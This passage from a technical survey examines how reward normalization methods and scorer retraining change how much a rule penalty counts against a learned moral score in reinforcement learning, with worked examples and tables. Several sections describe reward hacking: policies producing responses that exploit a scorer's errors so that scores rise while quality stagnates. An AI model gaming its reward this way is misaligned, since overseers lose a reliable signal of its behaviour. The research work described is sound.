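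Variance voting was sensitive to stakes and found the compromise, which was switching. With X = 5 and equal credences, the weighted z-scores for that single decision are −0.20 for pushing, 0.39 for switching and −0.20 for doing nothing. Variance voting also gave the same results when the researchers multiplied the deontological values by 10. They trained each variant only once, so the experiments mainly show that these behaviors can occur.

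### An option nobody would choose

The method's main fault appears when the agent gets a third option, a "doomsday" that harms many people. In one example, the agent makes a single decision with X = 5 and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism.

| View | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday | Standard deviation without doomsday | Standard deviation with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −5 | −300 | 2 | 140 |
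| Deontological | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Without doomsday, the utilitarian preference for switching is 4/2 = 2 and the deontological preference against it is 1/0.5 = 2. Because these preferences are equally strong, the result depends only on the credences, and switching wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Adding the doomsday option shrinks the utilitarian preference for switching to 4/140, or 0.03, but shrinks the deontological preference for doing nothing only to 1/4.5, or 0.22. Weighted by credence, these become 0.017 and 0.089, so the agent does nothing and lets five people be hit. The doomsday option changes the decision even though both views rank it last.

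Averaging over decisions doesn't solve the problem. If each episode is one choice and X is spread evenly from 1 to 10, switching requires the following credences in utilitarianism.

| People on the main track | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

A different divisor doesn't help much either. In the single decision with doomsday, the required credence is 89% with equal variance, 88% with equal range, and 87% with the difference between best and average. The choice of divisor matters far less here than whether doomsday is included.

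Ecoffet and Lehman consider deleting any option that every theory ranks below another. That works in this example, but a third theory that favored doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would keep that option in. Nash voting passed the doomsday test. Arrow's theorem on voting implies that no deterministic method of this kind can both ignore irrelevant options and respect unanimous preferences, unless one theory always determines the outcome. A fixed λ/w avoids this conflict because it assumes an exchange rate between the views from the start.

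The same thing can happen when a normalizer uses sampled responses. In the example of the kept confidence, response A keeps the secret and has a learned score of 1, while B reveals it and scores 4. Suppose the designer z-scores both terms, with a weight of 1 on the score and 0.5 on the rule. If the policy samples only A and B, their totals are −0.5 and 0.5, so training favors revealing the secret. If it also samples a third response that reveals the secret cruelly and scores −30, the totals for A and B become 1.31 and 0.45, and training favors keeping the secret. With a fixed penalty, the cruel response would not affect the comparison between A and B.

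Larger samples make such reversals less erratic, but the spread of the learned scores still depends on how often the policy produces terrible responses. As training eliminates those responses, the scores bunch together, and each point of difference between them counts for more.

An agent's choices can keep the divisors from settling. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two theories, each with a credence of 0.5, that disagree equally strongly about a first move. Following the second theory leads to a state where more is at stake under that theory, which raises its variance to 1,300, against 1,252 for the first. The second theory then has slightly less influence, so the agent switches to the first theory's move. The case is symmetrical, so the agent soon switches back, and the cycle never ends. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a policy that chose each move half the time would be stable,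 but they didn't test one.

### Dividing by a policy's own return

Another way to set the scale is to ask how much an agent devoted to one view could achieve. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, along with a policy that imitates the expert. They then divide each learned reward by the absolute value of the total that its own imitation policy earns:

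normalized reward = fᵢ(s,a) / |J(πᵢ)|

where fᵢ is the learned reward and J(πᵢ) is the expected total for the imitation policy πᵢ.

A person compares pairs of the agent's attempts, and the algorithm uses the answers to learn how much weight each reward should have. If one reward had very large values, a single answer could rule out most of the possible weights. Dividing by the return reduces that risk. It isn't intended to give the rewards an equal say, and the person's comparisons set the trade-off between them.

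In one test, an agent had to use a fire extinguisher and could also rescue six people. The simulated judge put rescues first. After 10 comparisons, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher, and after 25 it closely matched the judge's priorities. Peschl and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the division, so the result supports learning weights from comparisons more than it supports this divisor.

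Adding a doomsday option wouldn't change the divisor, provided the imitation policy never chose it. But the divisor depends on where each reward has its zero. In the trolley case, the best deontological policy does nothing and earns 0, so its return can't be used as a divisor. Any rule penalty has this problem, since a policy that never breaks the rule also earns 0. A Bradley-Terry score has a related problem, because its arbitrary constant changes the return. Measuring the return relative to a random policy would remove the constant, but the random policy sometimes chooses doomsday, so the irrelevant option would affect the result again.

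## PopArt and other adaptive rescaling

Some training algorithms rescale rewards for reasons unrelated to balancing values. GRPO compares a response with others to the same prompt. PPO instead trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the total reward the policy will earn from a given situation. The advantage is the reward the policy actually earned minus that prediction. PopArt is a method for training value networks when the size of the rewards isn't known in advance. It was designed to keep learning stable, but some ways of using it also change how much a rule penalty counts against a moral score.

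### Targets of unknown size

A value network learns by reducing the squared error between its prediction and a target, which is the total reward. Larger errors cause larger changes to the network, so huge targets can destroy what it has learned, while tiny ones produce little learning. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that the lower layers are especially sensitive to the scale of the targets. Doubling every target quadruples the updates to these layers once the last layer has adjusted to the new scale. Targets also grow as the policy improves, since an agent that scores 10 points a game at first may later score 10,000.

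DQN, an earlier system for playing Atari video games, avoided the problem by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. With clipping, a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man counts the same as a ghost worth up to 1,600 points, so the agent learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size. Clipping a blended objective would lose similar information, because totals of −5 and −50 would both become −1.

### How PopArt works

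PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The last layer of the value network computes a normalized prediction, n = W·h + b, where h is the output of the layers below, W is a weight and b is a constant. PopArt converts this to a prediction on the targets' original scale, σ·n + μ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets.

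Each time a new target G arrives, the algorithm takes three steps.

1. It updates the running averages of the target and its square, and recomputes σ:

 μ' = (1 − β)μ + βG

 ν' = (1 − β)ν + βG²

 σ' = √(ν' − μ'²)

2. It adjusts the last layer so that ordinary predictions stay the same:

 W' = (σ/σ')W

 b' = (σb + μ − μ')/σ'

3. It trains the network toward the normalized target, (G − μ')/σ'.

The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the averages follow new data.

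Suppose μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 0.1, which makes ν = 5, and let W = 1 and b = 0. In one situation h is 1.5, so the prediction is 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4. A target of 10 from a different situation then raises the mean to 1.9 and the standard deviation to 3.3. The second step changes W to 0.606 and b to −0.273. This lowers the normalized prediction for the first situation from 1.5 to 0.636, but the ordinary prediction is still 3.3 × 0.636 + 1.9 = 4. Without the second step, the ordinary prediction would have risen to 6.85.

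The normalized target is (10 − 1.9)/3.3 = 2.45. It would have been 4.5 with the old statistics. Because the statistics change before the network does, the absolute value of a normalized target can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), however extreme the reward. That limit is 3 when β is 0.1 and about 100 when β is 0.0001.

### Experiments with PopArt

van Hasselt and colleagues first tested the method on rare, extreme targets. A small network learned to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into ordinary integers, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Plain training needed a small step size to survive the rare examples, so it learned the common ones slowly. Rescaling without the second step was faster, but each rare target spoiled the predictions for ordinary numbers. Full PopArt did much better than either. A rare violation with a large penalty would give a value network much the same pattern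 of targets.

They then removed reward clipping from a version of DQN and added PopArt. Across 57 Atari games, the new agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32. The median change in score was +0.4% and the mean was +34%. Its behavior often changed more than one would expect from these averages. In Ms. Pac-Man it began to hunt ghosts, and in Time Pilot it went straight for a valuable mothership, which earned points quickly but lowered its final score. PopArt made it practical to train on the unclipped rewards, and those rewards produced the new behavior.

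Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single policy on many games. The value network had a separate output, called a head, for each game, with its own μ and σ. They also used the normalized advantages to update the policy, so that games with large scores wouldn't dominate the updates. They reported results on a scale where 100% is human performance.

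| Training games | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, true rewards (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| 30 three-dimensional tasks (mean, capped at 100% per task) | 60.6% | 73.5% |

On the Atari games, separate heads without normalization did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, so the gain there came from the rescaling. The running statistics varied widely between games. The mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. In some games, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

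In a more recent test that isolates reward scale, Luo (2026, *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*) trained an agent on Catch, a game of catching a falling ball, and multiplied all its rewards by a constant. A score near 0 means random play, and 1 means perfect play. Each result summarizes 12 runs.

| Reward multiplier | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
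| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt restored learning when rewards were very large, slightly reduced performance at the normal scale and didn't help when rewards were very small. The last result may be due to the constant of 0.0001 in this version of PopArt, though Luo didn't test this. The constant is normally there to prevent division by zero, but rewards of ±0.001 have a variance of at most 0.000001. If the constant acts as a minimum for the variance, the normalized rewards would be only about a tenth of their usual size.

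### Failures and alternatives

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) tested PopArt in their Atari agent in *Observe and Look Further*. The agent learned some games, but its overall performance was significantly worse than with their own method. A quarter of every training batch came from an expert player, so very large rewards appeared from the start. The researchers suggest that PopArt did worse because the network may have changed drastically before the running statistics adjusted.

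Their own method squashes the values instead, using the function

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

Pohlen and colleagues prove that this squashing keeps the best policy the same when each action's outcome is certain. The proof doesn't cover uncertain outcomes, where squashing a blended total could weaken a severe penalty. Suppose an action earns 5 points of learned score but has a 10% chance of breaking a rule with a penalty of 100. Its average total is −5, so an agent should prefer doing nothing, which earns 0. After squashing, the average is about +0.37, so the agent would prefer to act.

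Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, propose dividing each prediction error by a σ that depends on the rewards alone:

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E[G²]

Here R is the reward at one step, G is the total of future rewards, and γ is the discount, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The discount varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. For a chatbot that gets one reward per response, σ² is the variance of the reward. The statistics cover all the data the agent has seen, so they change more slowly than PopArt's.

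In the game Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a sudden reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's statistics jumped in response, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Return-based scaling remained stable. A very large rule penalty that almost never applies would be much like that reset.

In tests on 57 games, with one run per game, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with one value head. It greatly improved the scores of an agent with ten heads, which used different discounts and either clipped or true rewards. PopArt also helped the ten-head agent, but the median score was much lower than with return-based scaling.

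Schaul and colleagues think the one-head agent gained little because Adam, the algorithm that updated its network, already compensated for much of the scale. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. If every gradient is ten times larger, the divisor is too, and the update hardly changes. They found that Adam compensated for large losses but not for small ones, because it adds its own small constant to the divisor.

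Adam doesn't remove every effect of reward scale. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, found that reward scale could determine whether simulated robots learned at all. They point out that Adam cancels a constant factor in the policy's gradient, but that changing a value network's targets also changes how far they are from its current predictions. Ichihara and colleagues cite later evidence that PPO is sensitive to reward scale.

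Adam also leaves the ratio of λ to w unchanged in a blended objective, because it receives the gradient of the combined terms and can only rescale it. Adam doesn't cancel a change in the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty either, because doubling the reward doubles only part of the gradient.

### One divisor or two

Whether PopArt changes the moral trade-off depends on what each σ measures. Suppose the value network has one head, which predicts the blended total. If V is its prediction, the normalized advantage is

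A = (w·s − λ·v − V)/σ

As in summed GRPO, the learned score and the penalty share a divisor, so the break-even gap remains λ/w however σ changes.

Now suppose the network has one head for the learned score and another for violations, each with its own PopArt statistics, and the designer adds their normalized advantages:

A = w·(s − V_s)/σ_s − k·(v − V_v)/σ_v

The break-even gap is now (k/w)·(σ_s/σ_v), as it was after z-scoring with running averages, and λ again has no effect. PopArt's second step doesn't change this, because it preserves each head's unnormalized predictions while the policy learns from the normalized advantages.

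The successes with many heads are weak evidence for adding normalized advantages in this way, because a moral objective has to weigh both terms in the same response. In Hessel and colleagues' experiment, each attempt belonged to one game, so the agent never had to give up points in Bowling to earn them in Crazy Climber. In Schaul and colleagues' experiment, the agent followed one head at a time.

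Some newer methods combine separately normalized objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the critic one head per objective and rescales the signals before the policy update to balance objectives of different sizes. *LightningRL* (2026), on fast text generation, and *Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into computer programs, describe normalizing each objective separately within groups, as GDPO does.

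Parts of a reward can have separate critic heads and still share a divisor. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) trained a critic with one head for each part of a robot's reward. They note that standardizing each part's advantage separately would eliminate the parts' relative scale, so they subtract each part's mean and divide every part by the standard deviation of the combined advantage. With a blended objective, this would keep the break-even gap at λ/w. Their method outperformed ordinary PPO by an average of 4.6% over 13 tasks, but it also removed conflicts between the parts' gradients, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the shared divisor.

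Keeping the heads separate can help. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from many versions of a game. A critic that can't tell the versions apart predicts their average, which is too low for the easy ones and too high for the hard ones. A poor move in an easy version can then get a positive advantage. Using separate heads for different versions raised scores on unseen levels by 40.8% across 16 games. Liu and colleagues describe this as complementary to rescaling, because separate heads keep predictions apart while rescaling controls their size. A blended objective needs separate heads less, because both terms apply to the same response and it is enough to predict their sum accurately.

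### How the exchange rate moves

When the two terms have separate divisors, the policy's behavior determines how much learned score offsets one violation. None of these experiments measured that amount for a moral objective, but it follows from the formulas. Suppose each response gets one learned score and one violation label, the running statistics cover many prompts, and k = w = 1. As before, σ_v = √(p(1 − p)) when a fraction p of responses break the rule, so one violation lowers the normalized advantage by 1/σ_v.

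| Violation rate | σ_v | Normalized cost of one violation | σ_s | Normalized value of one score point | Break-even gap in score points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.5 |

In the example of the kept confidence, the response that reveals the secret has a learned score 3 points higher than the one that keeps it. Whether that lead outweighs the rule penalty depends on how often the assistant breaks the rule across all its responses, including those to other prompts. If it breaks the rule in 20% of them, the lead outweighs the penalty and training favors revealing the secret, but at 1% the lead is far too small.

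Rescaling the learned score also shifts the balance. As σ_s shrinks during training, a smaller gain in the learned score is enough to offset the penalty for breaking the rule. If σ_s falls to 0.25 while violations fall to 1%, the two changes cancel and the break-even gap returns to 2.5 points. But both signals are then four times as strong as they were at the start, so scorer errors also have four times the effect.

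The moving rate can even make the result of training depend on where it starts. Suppose rule-breaking responses lead by 3 points on average on every prompt, scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1, w = 1 and k = 0.5. The lead itself now adds to the spread of the scores, so

σ_s = √(1 + 9p(1 − p))

The break-even gap is about 2.0 points at a violation rate of 20% and 5.2 at a rate of 1%. It equals the lead of 3 when the rate is 3.9%. Below that rate, training reduces violations toward zero. Above it, violations become more common until they make up about 96% of responses, where the gap is again 3. Under identical settings, a model that starts at 3% would therefore learn to follow the rule, while one that starts at 5% would learn to break it. With a fixed λ, the direction of training doesn't depend on the starting rate. Setting k equal to w removes the tipping point in this example,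 because the gap is then always larger than 3.

### Delays and minimum divisors

These figures assume that the running averages keep up with the policy. Hessel and colleagues used β = 0.0003, so the averages take about 2,300 updates to move halfway to a new value. If the violation rate fell suddenly from 20% to 1%, the average would still be 10.5% at that point, and the penalty for a violation would be 3.3 instead of 10. If the rate then jumped from a settled 1% back to 20%, the penalty would start at 10 and gradually fall to 2.5. Violations would therefore be penalized too lightly just after the assistant improved and too heavily just after it got worse.

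Statistics computed over all responses so far adapt even more slowly. If 20% of the first 10,000 responses and 1% of the next 90,000 broke the rule, the overall rate would be 2.9% and the rescaled penalty for a violation would be about 6. Return-based scaling therefore reduces sudden jumps in the exchange rate but doesn't keep it constant.

A faster running average makes the penalty for a violation erratic. Suppose β = 0.01, the value Luo used, with one response per update and a running violation rate of 1%. After 100 responses that follow the rule, the running rate has fallen to 0.37% and the penalty has risen to 16.6. Updating the statistics before the policy reduces the penalty for the next violation to 8.6, while updating the policy first applies the full 16.6, nearly twice as much. The original PopArt algorithm updates the statistics first. Hessel and colleagues updated the network first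 and considered it unnecessary to update the statistics first for their game-playing agents.

Most implementations also set a minimum, or floor, for σ to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Hessel and colleagues used 0.0001, and Schaul and colleagues used 0.001 in their PopArt comparison. For a rule penalty, the floor determines how large the rescaled penalty for a very rare violation can be.

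| Smallest allowed σ_v | Violation rate at which the floor takes effect | Cost of a violation below that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001% | 10,000 |

Once the violation rate falls below the floor's threshold, a violation carries a fixed penalty again, as it did under λ. Setting the floor at 0.1 instead of 0.001 to prevent numerical errors makes the rule up to 100 times weaker relative to the learned score. If the algorithm updates the statistics before normalizing, β also limits the normalized penalty, to about 58 when β is 0.0003. Limits on the size of each policy update can also reduce the effect of an extreme penalty.

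The same floor on the standard deviation can affect the two terms differently. A floor of 0.1 doesn't affect logit scores with a standard deviation of 1. But if the scorer returns probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.02, dividing by 0.1 instead of 0.02 gives the moral score a fifth of the influence that separate normalization was supposed to give it.

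## What changes when the moral scorer is retrained

Developers retrain scorers to add new examples, correct mistakes or keep up with a policy whose responses have changed. The new scorer replaces the old one in the objective, while w and λ keep their values. Whether the rule still holds depends on how the new scores differ from the old ones.

### Four kinds of change

A new scorer can differ from the old one in four ways on the same responses. It can add a constant to every score, multiply every score by the same number, move some parts of the scale more than others while keeping the ranking, or change which acts score well.

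The next table applies each change to the kept-confidence example, with w = 1 and λ = 5. Response A keeps the secret, B reveals it kindly, and a third response, C, keeps it rudely.

| Scorer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Constant of 3 added | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Stretched by 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
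| Longer upper tail | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Different ranking | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Adding a constant to the learned scores raises both totals equally, so A still wins. Stretching the scores or lengthening their tail makes B win, even though the scores rank the three responses in the same order as before. In the last row, the new training data come from judges who value discretion more, and the score now agrees with the rule. Developers often retrain a scorer to get this last kind of change, and they may not notice if the other changes happen too.

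Distinguishing a stretch from a change of shape takes at least three responses. Stretching the scores by a factor of 2 and then subtracting 1 would also turn scores of 1 and 4 into 1 and 7, but it would give C a score of −1 instead of 0.

### The tipping point

If a new scorer multiplies every score by c, A's total becomes c and B's becomes 4c − 5. B overtakes A when c exceeds 5/3, or about 1.67. When c is 1.5, A still leads by 1.5 to 1.

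In general, the tipping point is λ / (w × old gap). A violation that led by 4.5 points wins after a stretch of just over 1.11, while one that led by 1 point needs a stretch of more than 5. Doubling every score therefore reverses every case where the violation led by between 2.5 and 5 points. In Bradley-Terry terms, these are the cases where 92.4% to 99.3% of judges favored breaking the rule. A stretch below 1 makes the rule stricter. If every score is halved, the penalty outweighs any lead under 10 old points.

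### How cleaner labels stretch the scores

The gap between two moral scores can grow even if no one's moral views change. A gap of 3 means that 95% of labels favor B, and a gap of 6 means that 99.75% do. If 4.5% of the old labels were mistakes, such as misread prompts or wrong clicks, more careful labeling would raise agreement from 95% to 99.75%. If the scorer fit both the old and new labels well, retraining would double the gap, and the assistant would learn to reveal the secret.

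Mistakes affect some gaps much more than others.

| Gap with clean labels | Gap when 4.5% of labels are wrong | Stretch from cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.73 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

If 4.5% of the labels are mistakes, even a clearly better response can win at most 95.5% of them, so the gap between two responses' moral scores can't exceed about 3.1. Retraining the scorer without those mistakes barely changes the gaps in close cases but widens them in lopsided ones, so it does more than rescale every gap by the same factor. With a rule penalty of 5, a response that breaks the rule can come close to winning only in lopsided cases, where its moral score is much higher than the alternative's.

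Other improvements in labeling have similar effects. If each annotator picks the same response 80% of the time, the majority of five independent annotators picks it 94% of the time, and the score gap grows from 1.39 to 2.79. Clearer instructions that halved the spread of annotators' personal biases would exactly double every gap, because that spread sets the unit of the score. Simulated annotators can be perfectly consistent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) used a large reward model as the judge and always marked the response it scored higher as the winner, so the data contained no disagreement to limit the gaps.

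After any of these changes, a violation still needs more than 99.3% of the labels to outweigh a penalty of 5. But the same moral difference now gets a larger share of the labels.

### Why accuracy tests miss a stretch

A common test of a new scorer is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Stretching all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which of two is higher, so accuracy stays the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the related point that a reward model can produce arbitrarily low reward variance whatever its accuracy, so an accurate scorer may train a policy very slowly. In a blended objective, a rule with a fixed penalty can be almost unbreakable with one scorer and have almost no effect with another that is equally accurate.

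Two other tests, log-loss and calibration, do depend on the size of the gaps. Log-loss here is the Bradley-Terry training loss computed on held-out comparisons, and calibration is how closely predicted agreement matches actual agreement. The next table shows both for comparisons like the one between A and B.

| Scorer and labels | Gap | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Accuracy | Log-loss |
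|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer, old labels | 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.19 |
| New scorer, old labels | 6 | 99.75% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.29 |
| New scorer, cleaner labels | 6 | 99.75% | 99.75% | 99.75% | 0.02 |

The stretch raises the log-loss by half on the old labels and makes the predictions overconfident. On the cleaner labels, the predictions are accurate again and the log-loss is very low, so the scorer appears to have improved on every test even though the rule no longer holds in this case. A developer has to test both scorers against the same labels to detect the stretch.

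*Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) reports that two training methods from 2024, PPO-M and PPO-C, reduced calibration error while maintaining accuracy. If such a correction narrows or widens the gaps between learned scores, it also changes how easily a higher score can offset the penalty for a rule violation.

### Measured changes between versions

No published study appears to have tracked how a moral scorer's scale changes across versions in a blended objective. The closest measurement concerns Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used the service to rescore about 99,000 prompts that it had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

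| Measure | Original scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |

The texts were identical, so the differences came from the service. The narrower spread alone would have changed a blended objective, because a fixed penalty of 0.5 equaled 1.9 standard deviations of the old scores and 2.3 of the new ones. The rule would have become about 23% stricter relative to the spread of the moral scores.

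The ranking changed too. About 10,000 prompts fell from above 0.5 to below it, while 232 rose from below it to above it. Each of the 232 therefore overtook each of the 10,000, which reversed the order of more than two million pairs.

The shape of the distribution also changed, at least on the scale from 0 to 1. The dataset's designers had chosen its sentences to fall evenly into four bands of toxicity, but the new scores put 49% in the lowest band and only 5% in the highest. Adding a constant to the old scores and multiplying them by a factor would have kept the sentences evenly spread, over a different range. The median fell from 0.5 to about 0.25 and the upper quartile from 0.75 to 0.5. Both drops are about 1.1 logits, so much of the apparent change in shape may be a constant added to the logits, which would cancel out of an objective that used them.

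Retraining can also change a rule penalty. If a designer had counted text scoring above 0.5 as a violation, almost half of the violations would have disappeared. Setting the threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate, as in the Jiminy Cricket experiments, would limit this effect. If a designer had added several of the service's scores together, the balance between them would also have changed, because the distribution of threat scores shifted about twice as far as the distribution of toxicity scores.

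Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months, and one model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that Perspective API's developers retrained it without providing changelogs or letting users stay on an old version. The service closes at the end of 2026, and nobody will be able to rescore old texts with it after that.

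Some of the service's earlier changes were clear improvements. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the service's first toxicity model with its fifth. The first performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and Hartmann and colleagues note that early evaluations found that "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. Correcting this changed the ranking, and designers should want to keep that change.

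*RewardVerse* (2026) measured a scorer before and after training on the same 240 test items. The scorer was a model that judges videos.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the score | +0.610 | +0.164 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.457 | 1.332 |
| Rank correlation with the reference scores | 0.222 | 0.458 |

The spread nearly tripled, far beyond the tipping point of 1.67 in the kept-confidence example. Training used differences between scores, not their absolute values, but it changed the average, the spread and the ranking together. However, the comparison is between a general-purpose model and one trained for the task, so the changes are probably larger than they would be between two versions of a mature scorer.

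### Retraining with a different seed

Two scorers trained on the same human preferences can still disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preferences, producing 25 scorers for each task and model size.

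The largest scorers, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The researchers then paired these scorers and had each scorer in a pair pick the best of 16 responses.

| Task | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40% | 57% |
| Helpful conversation | 44% | 55% |

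The scorers agreed far more often than the roughly 6% expected by chance, but those with different pretraining seeds still chose different responses more than half the time. A developer who changes only the seed may therefore change which acts score best, with little effect on measured accuracy. The scorers also disagreed more as a policy was trained to score well on one of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues don't compare the spread of scores between seeds, but their averages let us compare model sizes. On summaries, the best of 32 responses scored 1.26 points above the average response with the smallest scorers and 2.01 points above it with the largest, an increase by a factor of about 1.6. In conversation, the gaps were 1.61 and 1.71, a factor of only 1.06. The larger scorers were also more accurate, so these figures don't reflect a change of scale alone. They still suggest that moving to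 a larger scorer can bring an objective close to a tipping point on one task and hardly affect it on another.

### Repeated retraining

In iterated training, developers alternate between updating the policy and retraining the scorer on the policy's latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process, mostly with eight seeds per method. In each round, a small policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, and the researchers trained a new scorer from the same starting model. Reward hacking declined over the rounds, most when they trained each scorer on all the comparisons collected so far. The improvement slowed after the third round.

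Before comparing a scorer with the simulated judge, Wolf and colleagues z-scored the rewards from both, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. But when the objective includes a fixed λ, rescaling the reward can change the ranking, and z-scoring hides any change in scale. The most successful method also had four times as many comparisons to train on by the fourth round as in the first, and the extra training steps could have widened the gaps between scores.

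Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can also reinforce a scorer's mistakes. A policy that has found an error in the scorer produces more responses that exploit it, and the next scorer learns from those responses. In simulations, this reinforcement was most likely when the scorer was too simple to represent what people valued.

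Their remedy adjusts each response's reward for how it is likely to influence the next scorer. They tested it over 500 rounds on a 1-billion-parameter policy, retraining only the last layer of the scorer. One version used the simulated judge's preferences to find the scorer's errors. In comparisons scored by another model on 817 test questions, its answers beat those from standard iterated training 63% of the time, excluding ties. A more practical version, which estimated the errors from the change in scores between two successive scorers, won 55% of the time on the same measure.

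The practical version could give undeserved bonuses if retraining stretches the scores. It gives a bonus to a response whose lead has grown, on the assumption that the old scorer underrated it. If cleaner labels double every lead, responses that already scored well would get the bonus whether or not the old scorer underrated them. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test this, because their simulated judge stayed the same throughout.

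According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), research is moving toward updating the scorer and the policy together during training. The number of moral-score points needed to offset a rule violation could then change slightly at every step, without a new scorer release to prompt developers to check it.

### A fixed scorer and a changing policy

A scorer can also become unreliable without being retrained. Ackermann and colleagues describe how a policy's responses become less like those its scorer learned from, so scores keep rising while quality stagnates or falls.

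In the example of the kept confidence, a fixed scorer gives response A, which keeps the secret, a 1 and response B, which reveals it, a 4. Suppose the policy finds a flattering new response that reveals the secret and scores 7. The break-even gap is still 5 points, but the new response scores 6 points more than A, so the assistant learns to reveal the secret. A retrained scorer could produce the same result by giving B a 7. Average scores rise during training in both cases, but rescoring stored copies of A and B shows which one occurred, because their scores change only if the scorer has changed.

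A fixed scorer doesn't always fail in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked one against an answer key on 25,600 of the policy's own responses. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy. That test was short and covered questions with known answers, which moral judgments seldom have.

Ackermann and colleagues retrained their scorer on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to produce. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate of its summaries over reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without new labels. They also measured the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one, and much of the gain may have come from that change. In a separate run, it alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

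### Which normalizers cancel which changes

The normalizers described earlier cancel different parts of a change in the scorer. The table also includes ranking, which replaces each score with its position in the group.

| Treatment of the learned score | Constant | Stretch | Change of shape | Change of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, or one divisor for the whole sum | Cancels | Remains | Remains | Remains |
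| Separate z-scoring within each group | Cancels | Cancels | Remains | Remains |
| Separate z-scoring with running averages | Cancels after a delay | Cancels after a delay | Remains | Remains |
| Squashing into probabilities | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Ranking within each group | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels | Remains |

If retraining multiplies the learned scores by a positive constant, z-scoring cancels that factor for the same reason it cancels λ. Wolf and colleagues prove that it also cancels an added constant. This works only if the statistics for the old and retrained scorers come from the same responses. If the policy has changed too, the standard deviation also reflects the new mix of responses.

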